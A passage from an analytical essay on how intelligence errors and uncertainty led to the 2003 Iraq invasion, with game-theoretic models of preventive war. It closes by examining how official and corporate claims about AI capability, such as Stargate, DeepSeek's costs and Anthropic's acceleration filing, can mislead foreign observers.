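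Powell began by quoting Blix's remark of 27 January that Iraq had not genuinely accepted, "not even today", the disarmament demanded of it. In a reply published by ReliefWeb, Iraq accused Powell of misquoting Blix, but Powell's wording was accurate and the reply gave almost the same words. Iraq had a better argument about context, since Blix had been comparing Iraq with South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, and had also described ways Iraq was cooperating.

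### What the inspectors reported

UNMOVIC's inspectors had returned on 27 November 2002. By the end of February they had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to a UN summary reproduced by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. The IAEA had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites by early March, including 21 it had never visited.

The heads of both bodies briefed the Council on 7 March (UN Security Council, *4714th meeting*, 2003). Blix reported that his teams had far less trouble getting into sites than UNSCOM had in the 1990s, and could inspect anywhere in Iraq without notice. They had looked for mobile weapons plants and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment. Ground-penetrating radar had found no underground weapons facilities. Iraq had destroyed 34 Al Samoud 2 missiles under supervision, and Blix called their destruction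 a substantial measure of disarmament.

Blix was not satisfied with Iraq, however. Its December declaration had contained no new documents, and he thought such an orderly administration should have more. UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq had taken many initiatives since the end of January, but Blix told the Council that these could not count as the "immediate" cooperation that Resolution 1441 required. The United States could therefore argue that Iraq was in breach of the resolution, even though nobody had found the weapons.

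Mohamed ElBaradei was much more definite about the nuclear question. After three months the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear-weapon programme". Iraqi industry had also decayed since the 1980s, which made a revival harder. Iraq had handed over design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes on the tubes. They showed that engineers had been trying to copy a rocket since before 1987, and that committees had repeatedly changed the required precision when the project stalled. This answered the best argument that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts could not have known this in October 2002, but the American government heard it from ElBaradei before the invasion. He also reported that the documents on uranium from Niger were not authentic and that there was no sign Iraq had imported magnets for centrifuges.

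Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". More time would have helped most with the nuclear question. ElBaradei had told the Council in February that inspectors could determine whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation, as UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reports. Making bomb fuel requires large plants, rare skills and imported machinery, and the inspectors had already examined the suspicious purchases. With a few more months, ElBaradei could probably have gone from reporting no evidence of a programme to firmly concluding that none existed.

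They could have settled less about the old chemical and biological weapons. Iraq was digging up a site where it had destroyed bombs in 1991, and had recovered eight complete bombs and some fragments. Inspectors might have been able to count the bombs destroyed there, but they would still have needed to know how many Iraq had made. Blix expected the same difficulty with anthrax that Iraq had poured into the ground, and warned that even advanced tests would leave results "open to interpretation".

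Inspectors could not have searched every lorry in Iraq for a mobile plant, but they could have checked the intelligence behind the claim. Blix told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. Each time inspectors found nothing at a site named by a foreign agency, that was evidence about the agency's sources as well as the site.

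The main difficulty with waiting was that Iraq cooperated because it was under threat. Blix and ElBaradei both gave outside pressure as a likely reason for Iraq's improved cooperation, and the United States could not keep an invasion force in the Gulf indefinitely. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister, offered a partial answer by proposing a deadline for each unresolved issue, as Blix had set for the missiles. But he did not explain how the Council would maintain the pressure if the troops went home.

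### Whether the intelligence caused the war

By the time ElBaradei spoke, Bush had probably already decided to invade. Chilcot's inquiry concluded that Bush decided in December 2002 that inspections would not work and that the United States would attack early in 2003. At the end of January Blair accepted an American timetable for war by mid-March. Historians disagree about whether there was ever a real chance of avoiding war, and Stieb (2023) reviews their views in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*. Melvyn Leffler thinks that Bush was undecided into the autumn of 2002 and made up his mind in January, after Iraq had failed to comply fully with the new inspections. Michael Mazarr thinks that the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, before it made any formal decision.

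Stieb divides most of the scholarship into two schools. Scholars of the *security school*, including Leffler and Jervis, argue that the administration invaded mainly to protect the United States, because the September 2001 attacks had made its leaders far less willing to live with a hostile state that they believed had forbidden weapons and links to terrorists. Scholars of the *hegemony school* argue that the main purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, and that the weapons were largely a pretext. Some of them think the administration wanted to demonstrate power, and others stress its hope of spreading democracy.

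Ahsan Butt makes the argument about power most directly, calling the invasion a "performative war" fought to restore *generalized deterrence*, a reputation for overwhelming strength and the will to use it. Butt argues that defeating the Taliban was not enough to do this after the attacks of September 2001. He quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, saying on the day of the attacks that the United States needed to bomb something else to prove that it was "big and strong". Iraq was a suitable target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular with Americans. In his view, Iraq's lack of nuclear weapons made it more attractive to attack, whereas on the security view the reason to attack was the danger that it would get them.

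Each school struggles to explain part of the decision. If the administration was mainly worried about weapons and terrorism, it is hard to see why it chose Iraq over North Korea, which had a more advanced weapons programme, or Iran, which did more to support terrorists. If it mainly wanted dominance, it is hard to see why the United States did not invade in 1998, when the inspectors left and Congress had just made overthrowing Saddam official policy. Stieb suggests that the desire for dominance explains why the United States chose Iraq, and fear after the September 2001 attacks explains the timing. He acknowledges that this combination is awkward, because the administration can hardly have been both set on regime change and open to disarming Iraq peacefully.

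The testimony does not settle the matter. Leffler relies heavily on interviews with former officials, who have an obvious interest in saying that they went to war reluctantly and to protect the country. Tenet wrote in his memoir that he doubted weapons were the principal cause. He was there, but he also had an interest in this view, since his agency's mistakes did less to cause the war if the weapons were only a pretext. New documents may not help much either. In October 2001 Blair wrote to Bush that they needed to deal with Saddam and could devise a strategy later. Butt reads this as agreement on war, while Leffler reads it as a plan to apply pressure with no fixed date.

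The belief that Iraq had weapons came before the October estimate and mattered more. Cheney had declared the question settled in August, and Bush asked the United Nations to act on 12 September, so the estimate cannot have persuaded them. But the wider belief made the war much easier to start. It was the basis of the administration's case to Congress and the Security Council, and Blair told Parliament that the weapons were the reason to act. If the agencies had reported that Iraq probably had some old shells and no nuclear programme, Bush might still have wanted to invade, but the vote in Congress would have been much harder to win, and Blair might not have been able to join him.

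### Pressure on the analysts

The presidential commission found no sign that political pressure caused the analysts' errors, but Bush had not authorised it to examine how policymakers used the analysts' judgements, so it could not address much of what critics meant by politicisation. Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East before the war, argues that the administration used the intelligence process to gather, and sometimes inflate, support for regime change instead of trying to learn what Iraq had. If he is right, policymakers skewed the intelligence by repeatedly asking for evidence on one side, and did not need to order analysts to change what they wrote.

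Chaim Kaufmann, an American political scientist, argued in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that open debate, which in theory should expose exaggerated threats in a democracy, failed to do so over Iraq. He blamed the White House's control over what intelligence became public, its greater authority on foreign policy than its critics, the country's continuing shock from September 2001, and a press and opposition that did little to challenge the claims. Rockefeller similarly complained in the Senate that the administration could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who released the missing qualifications risked prosecution.

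The strongest evidence of direct pressure concerns terrorism. According to Rockefeller, the Senate committee found that officials had pressed analysts to support links between Iraq and the September 2001 attacks, and that a Pentagon policy office had tried to shape the CIA's analysis. When that failed, the office wrote its own version and presented it to senior policymakers. The agencies still found no such link. Because they resisted the best-documented pressure, orders from above are unlikely to explain their errors about weapons, where the evidence of pressure is weaker. Most of those errors grew out of a suspicion that analysts already held.

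Pressure may still have made the analysts more confident. The Carnegie Endowment asks why the agencies' assessments became so much more dramatic and specific in 2002 if their faults were long-standing. This was partly because Curveball's reports and the tubes had arrived since the last full assessment. But bad evidence does not explain why the CIA removed the dissents and "we judge" from a paper meant for the public just before a vote. The case for politicisation is much stronger for how officials presented the intelligence than for how analysts first reached their conclusions.

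### The case for the defence

Defenders of the war answer that they acted on what almost everyone believed. In July 2003 Cheney told the American Enterprise Institute that six agencies had concluded Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could make a weapon within months to a year of acquiring enough fissile material for a bomb. The Washington Times (2003) reports that he called the warning about as blunt and disturbing as it could be. The warning was in the estimate, but it depended on Iraq getting material that the agencies thought it did not have. Blair has a better claim to have been misled. On 17 March 2003, the day his cabinet took the formal decision, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee was still advising him that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them.

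This is good evidence that the leaders were sincere about chemical and biological weapons. It is weaker evidence that the belief justified war, since other governments accepted that Iraq had to disarm but opposed the invasion. At the meeting of 7 March, Fischer spoke of an international threat from Iraqi weapons but still wanted inspections to continue. The dispute between Washington and Berlin was mostly about how urgent the danger was and whether Iraq could be disarmed without war.

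Defenders of the invasion also argue that Saddam never gave up his ambitions. After the Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004, Blair told Parliament that Saddam might not have had stockpiles ready for use but had "retained the intent and the capability" and was in breach of UN resolutions. The Survey Group's conclusions support the claim about intent, and someone who expected the sanctions to collapse could reasonably have thought that Saddam would eventually succeed. Chilcot allowed that military action might have been necessary at some point, but noted that Blair had given a different reason before the war, that Iraq was a current threat that could not be contained.

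Iraq's intent, without the weapons themselves, was a reason to keep watching the country and stop the sanctions from failing, but it did not require an invasion in March 2003, when inspectors were there and Iraq was destroying its missiles. Chilcot's inquiry judged that containment could have continued for some time, with changes. It found that by July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and driven more than a million people from their homes.

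## When uncertainty alone can lead to a preventive attack

Chilcot's view that containment could have continued assumes that the United States could have lived with some doubt about Iraq's weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that such doubt can cause a war by itself, even between governments that reason well. If they are right, better intelligence analysis would have made a mistaken invasion less likely but still possible.

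Their theory treats war as a failure of bargaining. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, this view has replaced an older picture of states fighting for victory. War is costly, so some settlement should usually leave both sides better off than fighting. The two sides may fail to reach one because they misjudge each other's strength or determination. They may also fail because a state growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its power later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

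### Why a strong state may attack a target that is building nothing

In Debs and Monteiro's theory, uncertainty alone can lead to a preventive attack when three conditions hold. First, the weapons effort must promise a large and rapid shift in power. An Iraqi nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam from invasion, and the United States expected that deterring or removing him would then be far harder than fighting an Iraq without one. Second, the strong state must be unable to see clearly whether the effort exists. After September 2001, American leaders doubted that their agencies would detect a new danger in time. Third, the strong state must expect its losses in a war to be small compared with the shift the war would prevent, as Americans who remembered their easy victory in 1991 did.

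If the strong state could see everything the suspect did, there would be no war. It could threaten to attack as soon as work began, and the suspect would believe the threat and never start. Debs and Monteiro find that this holds no matter how much the work would shift the balance of power.

William Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, reduced the theory to a simple game. In an example with invented numbers, a strong state loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if the suspect becomes armed. The suspect loses 30 if it builds weapons, which are worth 40 to it, and an attack always destroys them. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

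If the suspect never built weapons, the strong state would have no reason to attack, and the suspect could then build them safely. If the suspect always built them, the strong state would always attack, and building would be a waste. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices. The suspect builds 20 per cent of the time, so the strong state expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 by holding back, the same as by attacking. The strong state attacks 25 per cent of the time, so a suspect that builds has a 75 per cent chance of keeping weapons worth 40. Its expected gain is 30, equal to what it gives up to build them.

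| | Suspect builds | Suspect does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state attacks** | 5%: the attack stops a real programme | 20%: the attack is mistaken |
| **Strong state holds back** | 15%: the suspect becomes armed | 60%: nothing happens |

Four out of five attacks hit a suspect that is building nothing, and the strong state still misses three quarters of the real programmes. Governments do not choose wars at random, so these figures are best read as the frequency of each outcome across many similar disputes. In Debs and Monteiro's full model, the two sides face the choice repeatedly and the quality of the strong state's information can vary.

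Attacks are more often mistaken when the strong state loses less by attacking. If an attack meant losing only 5, the suspect would build just 5 per cent of the time, because the strong state would need very little suspicion to attack, and nineteen attacks in twenty would be mistaken. If an attack meant losing more than 100, the strong state would never attack. Uncertainty also hurts the strong state, which loses 20 on average, as much as if it always attacked. If it could see clearly what the suspect was doing, it would lose nothing.

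Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme, because a war with North Korea would have been more destructive. North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage on America's allies with conventional weapons. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, since the United States already had few military options there. They opposed a preventive war against Iran for similar reasons. Its main nuclear sites were deep underground or near cities, and a limited strike might have made it work harder on a bomb. By this reasoning, a strong state chooses its targets partly because they are weak, so a weak state can be attacked even if it has no weapons programme.

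### Rational doubt or misjudgement

Before co-writing *Paradigm Shift*, David Lake used the invasion to test bargaining theory in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010). He accepted that Iraq could not make a believable promise about future weapons. But he denied that missing information was an important obstacle to a settlement, because the failures in Washington and Baghdad were "of their own making". He called for a theory of war that accounts for how leaders actually form beliefs.

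In 2013 Lake answered Debs and Monteiro on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. He asked where the uncertainty had been, when everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. If so, the war resulted from a false belief that bargaining theory does not explain. Lake also thought that Saddam had deliberately obscured his programmes to deter Iran and Iraq's Shia majority. He could not see why Saddam did not give in when war was almost certain. He added that the administration had counted the cost of removing Saddam but not of governing Iraq afterwards.

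Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, replied that American officials were unsure whether Saddam was building weapons. The officials feared missing a future attempt, and the attacks of September 2001 had made them less willing to take that risk. Debs and Monteiro accepted that misperceptions played a part in the war, but argued that they were not really causes because war could have come without them.

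This last step is unconvincing, because something can cause an event without being necessary for it. Debs and Monteiro also start from a suspicion that came partly from bad analysis, above all of the aluminium tubes. They are more convincing about what officials believed, at least on nuclear weapons, since the intelligence agencies disagreed about Iraq's programme and did not expect a bomb for years. Lake's description better fits chemical and biological weapons, about which almost nobody in Washington had doubts. He is wrong that Saddam was still hiding the truth after the inspectors returned, because Iraqi officials were then hurrying to find evidence to give the inspectors.

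Spaniel argued that by mid-February 2003 the 100,000 American troops in Kuwait had convinced Saddam that the threat was real, and that Saddam began to cooperate. If a lack of information had been driving the United States to war, it should have started to negotiate then, but the administration ignored the opportunity.

Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix's reports were ambiguous right up to the invasion. This is fair for chemical and biological weapons. But in their own account the main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and the nuclear inspectors had just reported no sign of a revived programme. They also argued that, even if the United States had known that Iraq had no programmes in March 2003, its fear of missing a later one might have been enough to cause war. That is possible, but it changes the theory a good deal, because a suspect could then prove its innocence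 and still be attacked for what it might do in future.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023), a survey of models of conflict, distinguishes *misperception*, a failure to see clearly what an adversary has done, from *mistrust*, which is uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities. Inspectors in Iraq could do a lot to reduce misperception, but little to reduce mistrust about what Saddam would want once they had gone.

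Spaniel suggested that the strong state could partly remedy mistrust by offering the suspect concessions worth as much as the suspect would gain by arming. In the invented game, weapons worth 40 cost 30 to build, so a concession worth slightly more than 10 would make building pointless, even if nobody could observe it. Inspectors reduce the concession needed by closing off the cheapest places to build. If they raised the cost of building to 38, a concession worth slightly more than 2 would be enough. In Iraq's case the obvious concession was an end to sanctions, but American officials had in effect ruled that out while Saddam remained in power.

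### When it pays to look first

A government that suspects a rival can often investigate before it decides. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack costs 20 and always succeeds, that a rival which becomes armed costs 100, and that an inspection costs 2 and reveals for certain whether the rival has a programme. The government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it does.

- Doing nothing costs 0.5 × 100 = 50.
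- Attacking at once costs 20.
- Inspecting first, and attacking only if there is a programme, costs 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.

Inspecting first has the lowest average loss because half the time the government avoids a pointless attack. But the rival may finish its weapons while the inspectors are at work. If a real programme has a 20 per cent chance of finishing in that time, the government's average loss when the programme is real is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. The average loss from inspecting first is then 2 + 0.5 × 36 = 20, the same as from attacking at once.

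The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely the rival is to finish first, and on how strong the suspicion was to begin with:

| Belief that there is a programme | Do nothing | Attack at once | Inspect first, no risk of being late | Inspect first, 20% risk of being late | Inspecting beats attacking if the risk of being late is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 3 | 3.8 | Any level |
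| 20% | 20 | 20 | 6 | 9.2 | 88% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20% |
| 70% | 70 | 20 | 16 | 27.2 | 7% |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 20 | 34.4 | Never |

A government that is already 90 per cent sure gains little by inspecting, because the result will seldom change its mind. An exaggerated estimate therefore makes an attack look more justified and an inspection look like a waste of time.

The inspection must also be accurate. Suppose there is no danger of being late, but inspectors miss a real programme 20 per cent of the time. A missed programme does as much harm as one that finishes early, so at 50 per cent belief the expected loss from inspecting is again 20. If inspectors miss more than a quarter of real programmes, the government will still be more than 20 per cent sure that the rival has one after they find nothing. With these numbers it should attack anyway, so the inspection could not have changed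 its decision.

In early 2003, a few more months of nuclear inspections carried little risk because the agencies estimated that an Iraqi bomb was probably years away. Biological weapons were a harder case because they are easier to hide and quicker to make. But Iraq had them in 1991 and still failed to keep the coalition out of Kuwait, so a new stock would have shifted the balance of power much less than a nuclear bomb.

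### The one per cent doctrine

These calculations give a different result if the danger is large enough. In November 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, intelligence officials told Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. In a passage Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was even a one per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as though it were "a certainty", and that the issue was not "finding a preponderance of evidence". The remark was about Pakistan and al-Qaeda, but Debs and Monteiro call the invasion of Iraq the "paradigmatic application" of this doctrine.

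If the only alternative is to do nothing, an attack is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from attacking. If the loss from attacking is 20 and the probability is one per cent, the danger must threaten a loss of more than 2,000, twenty times the figure used above. Someone who imagines a nuclear explosion in New York could easily put the loss that high. If there is no limit to how bad the outcome could be, almost any suspicion justifies an attack. And if the one-per-cent estimates are accurate, about ninety-nine of every hundred such attacks will be against a danger that doesn't exist.

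The doctrine leaves out the option of inspecting first. With a danger of 2,000 and a one per cent suspicion, the expected loss from inspecting is 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2 if the inspectors finish in time, against 20 for attacking. Attacking is better only if a real programme has more than about a 90 per cent chance of finishing before the inspectors do. For a danger of 200,000, that threshold falls below one per cent. A huge danger can therefore justify an attack on a slight suspicion, but only if there is also some risk that the inspectors will be too late. Treating a one per cent chance as a certainty also hides the fact that weak suspicions are the ones most worth checking.

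In *Who's Counting*, the mathematician Paulos (2006) conceded that it can be right to act on risks well below one per cent, as people do when they are vaccinated against rare diseases. But vaccination is cheap and does little harm, while military action is terrible and irreversible. People will also misread a huge number of events as threats that meet the one per cent threshold.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, also objected in the London Review of Books in 2008 that the doctrine takes little account of the harm the response itself may do. He pointed to the deaths, civil war and long occupation that followed the invasion. By the doctrine's own logic, the agencies' warning that an invasion might provoke Iraqi terrorism should have counted against invading.

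The doctrine probably does not explain the invasion. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observed that the administration had clearly not treated every one per cent threat as a certainty, and interpreted the doctrine as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis. Before the war, officials publicly argued that Iraq certainly had weapons, not that a small chance was enough to justify an invasion. The doctrine better fits one part of their case, the fear that Saddam would give a weapon to terrorists, because the agencies had little confidence in any judgement about whether he would.

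### How well the premises fit Iraq

The theory requires a weapon that would quickly change the balance of power, and of Iraq's suspected weapons only a nuclear one would have done that. But the evidence for a nuclear weapon was the weakest, and Iraq was expected to take longest to get one. The agencies were most confident about chemical and biological weapons, which mattered less. The administration often called all of them "weapons of mass destruction," which made it easy to combine the agencies' confidence about chemical and biological weapons with the fear of a nuclear one.

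The premise that the strong state cannot clearly see its rival's weapons programs was true of Iraq before 1991 and again while the inspectors were away. By March 2003 it was less true, at least for nuclear weapons.

The premise that war would be cheap held only in the forecasts, which varied widely. Lawrence Lindsey, a White House economic adviser, said in September 2002 that the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, according to CNN Money (2003). The White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, immediately dismissed this. In December he estimated $50 billion to $60 billion, based on the first Gulf War, but then said that nobody could really tell. House Democrats estimated $93 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, expected that sending the troops would cost $9 billion to $13 billion and that the war would cost another $9 billion a month after that. At that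 rate, the total would have passed Daniels's upper figure within six months. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq War Cost Could Soar, Pentagon Says*, from February 2003, a supporter of the war said that the risk of doing nothing "far exceeds the risks of any action".

Twenty years later, *Blood and Treasure* (Crawford 2023) put the expected American budgetary cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at $2.89 trillion, about fifty times Daniels's figure, and the expected death toll at more than half a million people. These totals cover two decades and include the fighting in Syria, so one cannot attribute all of them to the decision of March 2003. But the forecasts would still have been far too low if only half the money came from the invasion.

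An error of this size can reverse the decision. In the invented example, attacking at once cost 20 and doing nothing cost 50. If the attack really costs 60, doing nothing is better than attacking, and inspecting first is better than either, at 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 32. A government that underestimates the cost of war will attack on weaker suspicion than it should, and will more often be wrong about its target.

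Lake suspected that the administration had left out the costs of governing Iraq on purpose, because an honest estimate would have lost it public support. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders offered a less cynical explanation in a comment on his post. Bush disliked nation-building and planned to remove Iraq's leaders while leaving its institutions largely intact, so he never considered the costs of an occupation. A president who thought that any invasion would mean rebuilding the country might have decided that the war would cost too much. Both explanations support Lake's view that the theory depends on estimates it cannot explain.

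Containment was expensive too. Davis, Murphy and Topel (2006) compared the two policies in *War in Iraq versus Containment*, using what people could have known in early 2003. Before the build-up for war, containing Iraq took about 28,000 American troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft, at roughly $14.5 billion a year. They estimated that this would cost nearly $300 billion in 2003 money over the likely life of a dangerous Iraqi regime, or $350 billion to $700 billion after allowing for the chance of a later war or a major terrorist attack. Views held before the invasion implied that the war would cost $100 billion to $870 billion, so a reasonable person could have thought it was the cheaper policy.

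They also expected containment to kill more Iraqis than war would. They put the deaths from the regime's violence and its misuse of money under sanctions at 10,000 to 30,000 a year. Over twenty years that would be 200,000 to 600,000 deaths, a range that includes Crawford's total. But they named a long, large-scale civil war as the strongest reason to doubt their conclusion, and Iraq soon had one. They also did not consider whether the United Nations could have lowered the toll without an invasion by changing the containment policy to do less harm to ordinary Iraqis.

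The figures from Davis and colleagues also allow a rough comparison for the spring of 2003. Ordinary containment cost about $1.2 billion a month, while the Congressional Budget Office expected the war to cost $9 billion a month. Keeping an invasion force in the Gulf while inspectors worked would have cost more than ordinary containment, though the United States had already paid to send it there. The inspectors were asking for more time measured in months, while the costs that worried Davis and colleagues built up over years.

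## Declared AI ambitions and what lies behind them

Saddam Hussein's government denied having the weapons that Washington feared. AI developers and the governments that back them more often announce what they plan to build, and sometimes claim to be closer to it than they are. A state considering sabotage against a rival's AI project would have thousands of these statements to read, most written for voters, shareholders or customers.

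Statements about AI can differ from actual capability in four ways. *Political bluster* is language that officials choose for its effect on the public or on rivals, regardless of what the systems can do. *Investor claims* describe what a company expects to build, in terms meant to raise money. *Misreporting* occurs when a third party incorrectly describes what a developer or government has said or done. *Understatement* means that a developer can do more than it tells the public. Bluster and investor claims tend to produce false positives, while understatement produces false negatives. Misreporting can produce either.

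### A new name for the same technology

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. AI researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which does not clearly exist yet. The order uses the term much more broadly. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people have set, so an email spam filter probably qualifies. The law firm Wiley Rein advised its clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super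 Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of the law.

Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" had a mainly American audience. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week before the order, Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development".

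The definition made clear that the order did not describe what American AI could do. But few people read definitions, and the new term soon appeared in documents that did not define it. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", although half of the twelve projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. An analyst abroad who counted such phrases would conclude that American government work on superintelligence had increased sharply at the end of September. Only the capital letters and the space between the words mark the special meaning, and a Chinese translation would lose both.

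Usage in Washington has since become less consistent. Trump gave his science adviser sixty days to draft a new legal definition. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will keep the term for frontier models at or near the real threshold. If he is right, the term will mean any AI in one branch of the government and the most advanced AI in another.

There can be real strength behind an empty label. American companies have the strongest public models in the world, and Trump could have made the same boast in accurate language. But his label does not help a foreign observer judge how strong those models are.

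### What companies tell investors

On 21 January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined Trump to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The announcement was aimed at lenders, suppliers and the new president, who liked large investment figures. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI, replied that the partners did not have the money.

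Musk had an interest in saying so, but that month he was largely right. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the venture had not yet completed a deal for any data centre. In September the partners named five more sites and described plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years. By then only part of one site was running, in Abilene, Texas, where two of eight planned buildings had opened. Builders had broken ground there months before the White House announcement.

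Counting the $500 billion as existing capability in January 2025 would have been badly wrong, but dismissing it entirely, as Musk did, would also have proved wrong within a year. Data centres are easy to check because they show up in satellite pictures and need planning permission and large connections to the electricity grid. The four years run until January 2029, so nobody can say yet whether the partners will spend the full amount.

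There is much less to photograph when a claim concerns the pace of research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

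This could easily be a sales pitch, because a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to suggest that its products will soon improve themselves. On the other hand, American law makes companies liable for material falsehoods in an S-1, and it is odd to boast that a product has reached a danger threshold. The reference to expectations makes the claim harder to test, since even a sincere forecast can turn out wrong.

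Investors had some independent evidence, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published its findings five days earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data about benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and on interviews with about fifteen employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

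METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

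The "twice as fast" estimate is much less exact than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. AI also does best on well-specified tasks, so the rest of the research may be speeding up less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went much further than METR, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

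Outsiders cannot repeat METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible reason, but it also means that a rival government would have less evidence to judge by than METR did. METR was not selling shares, and its findings make it likely that Anthropic's statement to investors rested on a real acceleration. The statement was probably better founded than most claims made that autumn, although it looked like the most self-serving.

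### Claims that changed in the retelling

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its language model V3. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

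A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and news stories around the world reported that a Chinese start-up had matched America's best AI for under six million dollars. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many of its chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and some Americans concluded that DeepSeek had lied.

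DeepSeek was honest about the cost, since its report was clear about what the number covered, but the people who repeated the number dropped the qualification. Some readers took it as the whole cost and overestimated how cheaply China could catch up. Others took it as a fraud and were tempted to dismiss the model as well. The model was good, and anyone with enough computers could check this by running it, because DeepSeek had published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

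Claims about China's intentions are harder to test than claims about cost. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts.

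*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI was already warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman had been using the story as a sales pitch.

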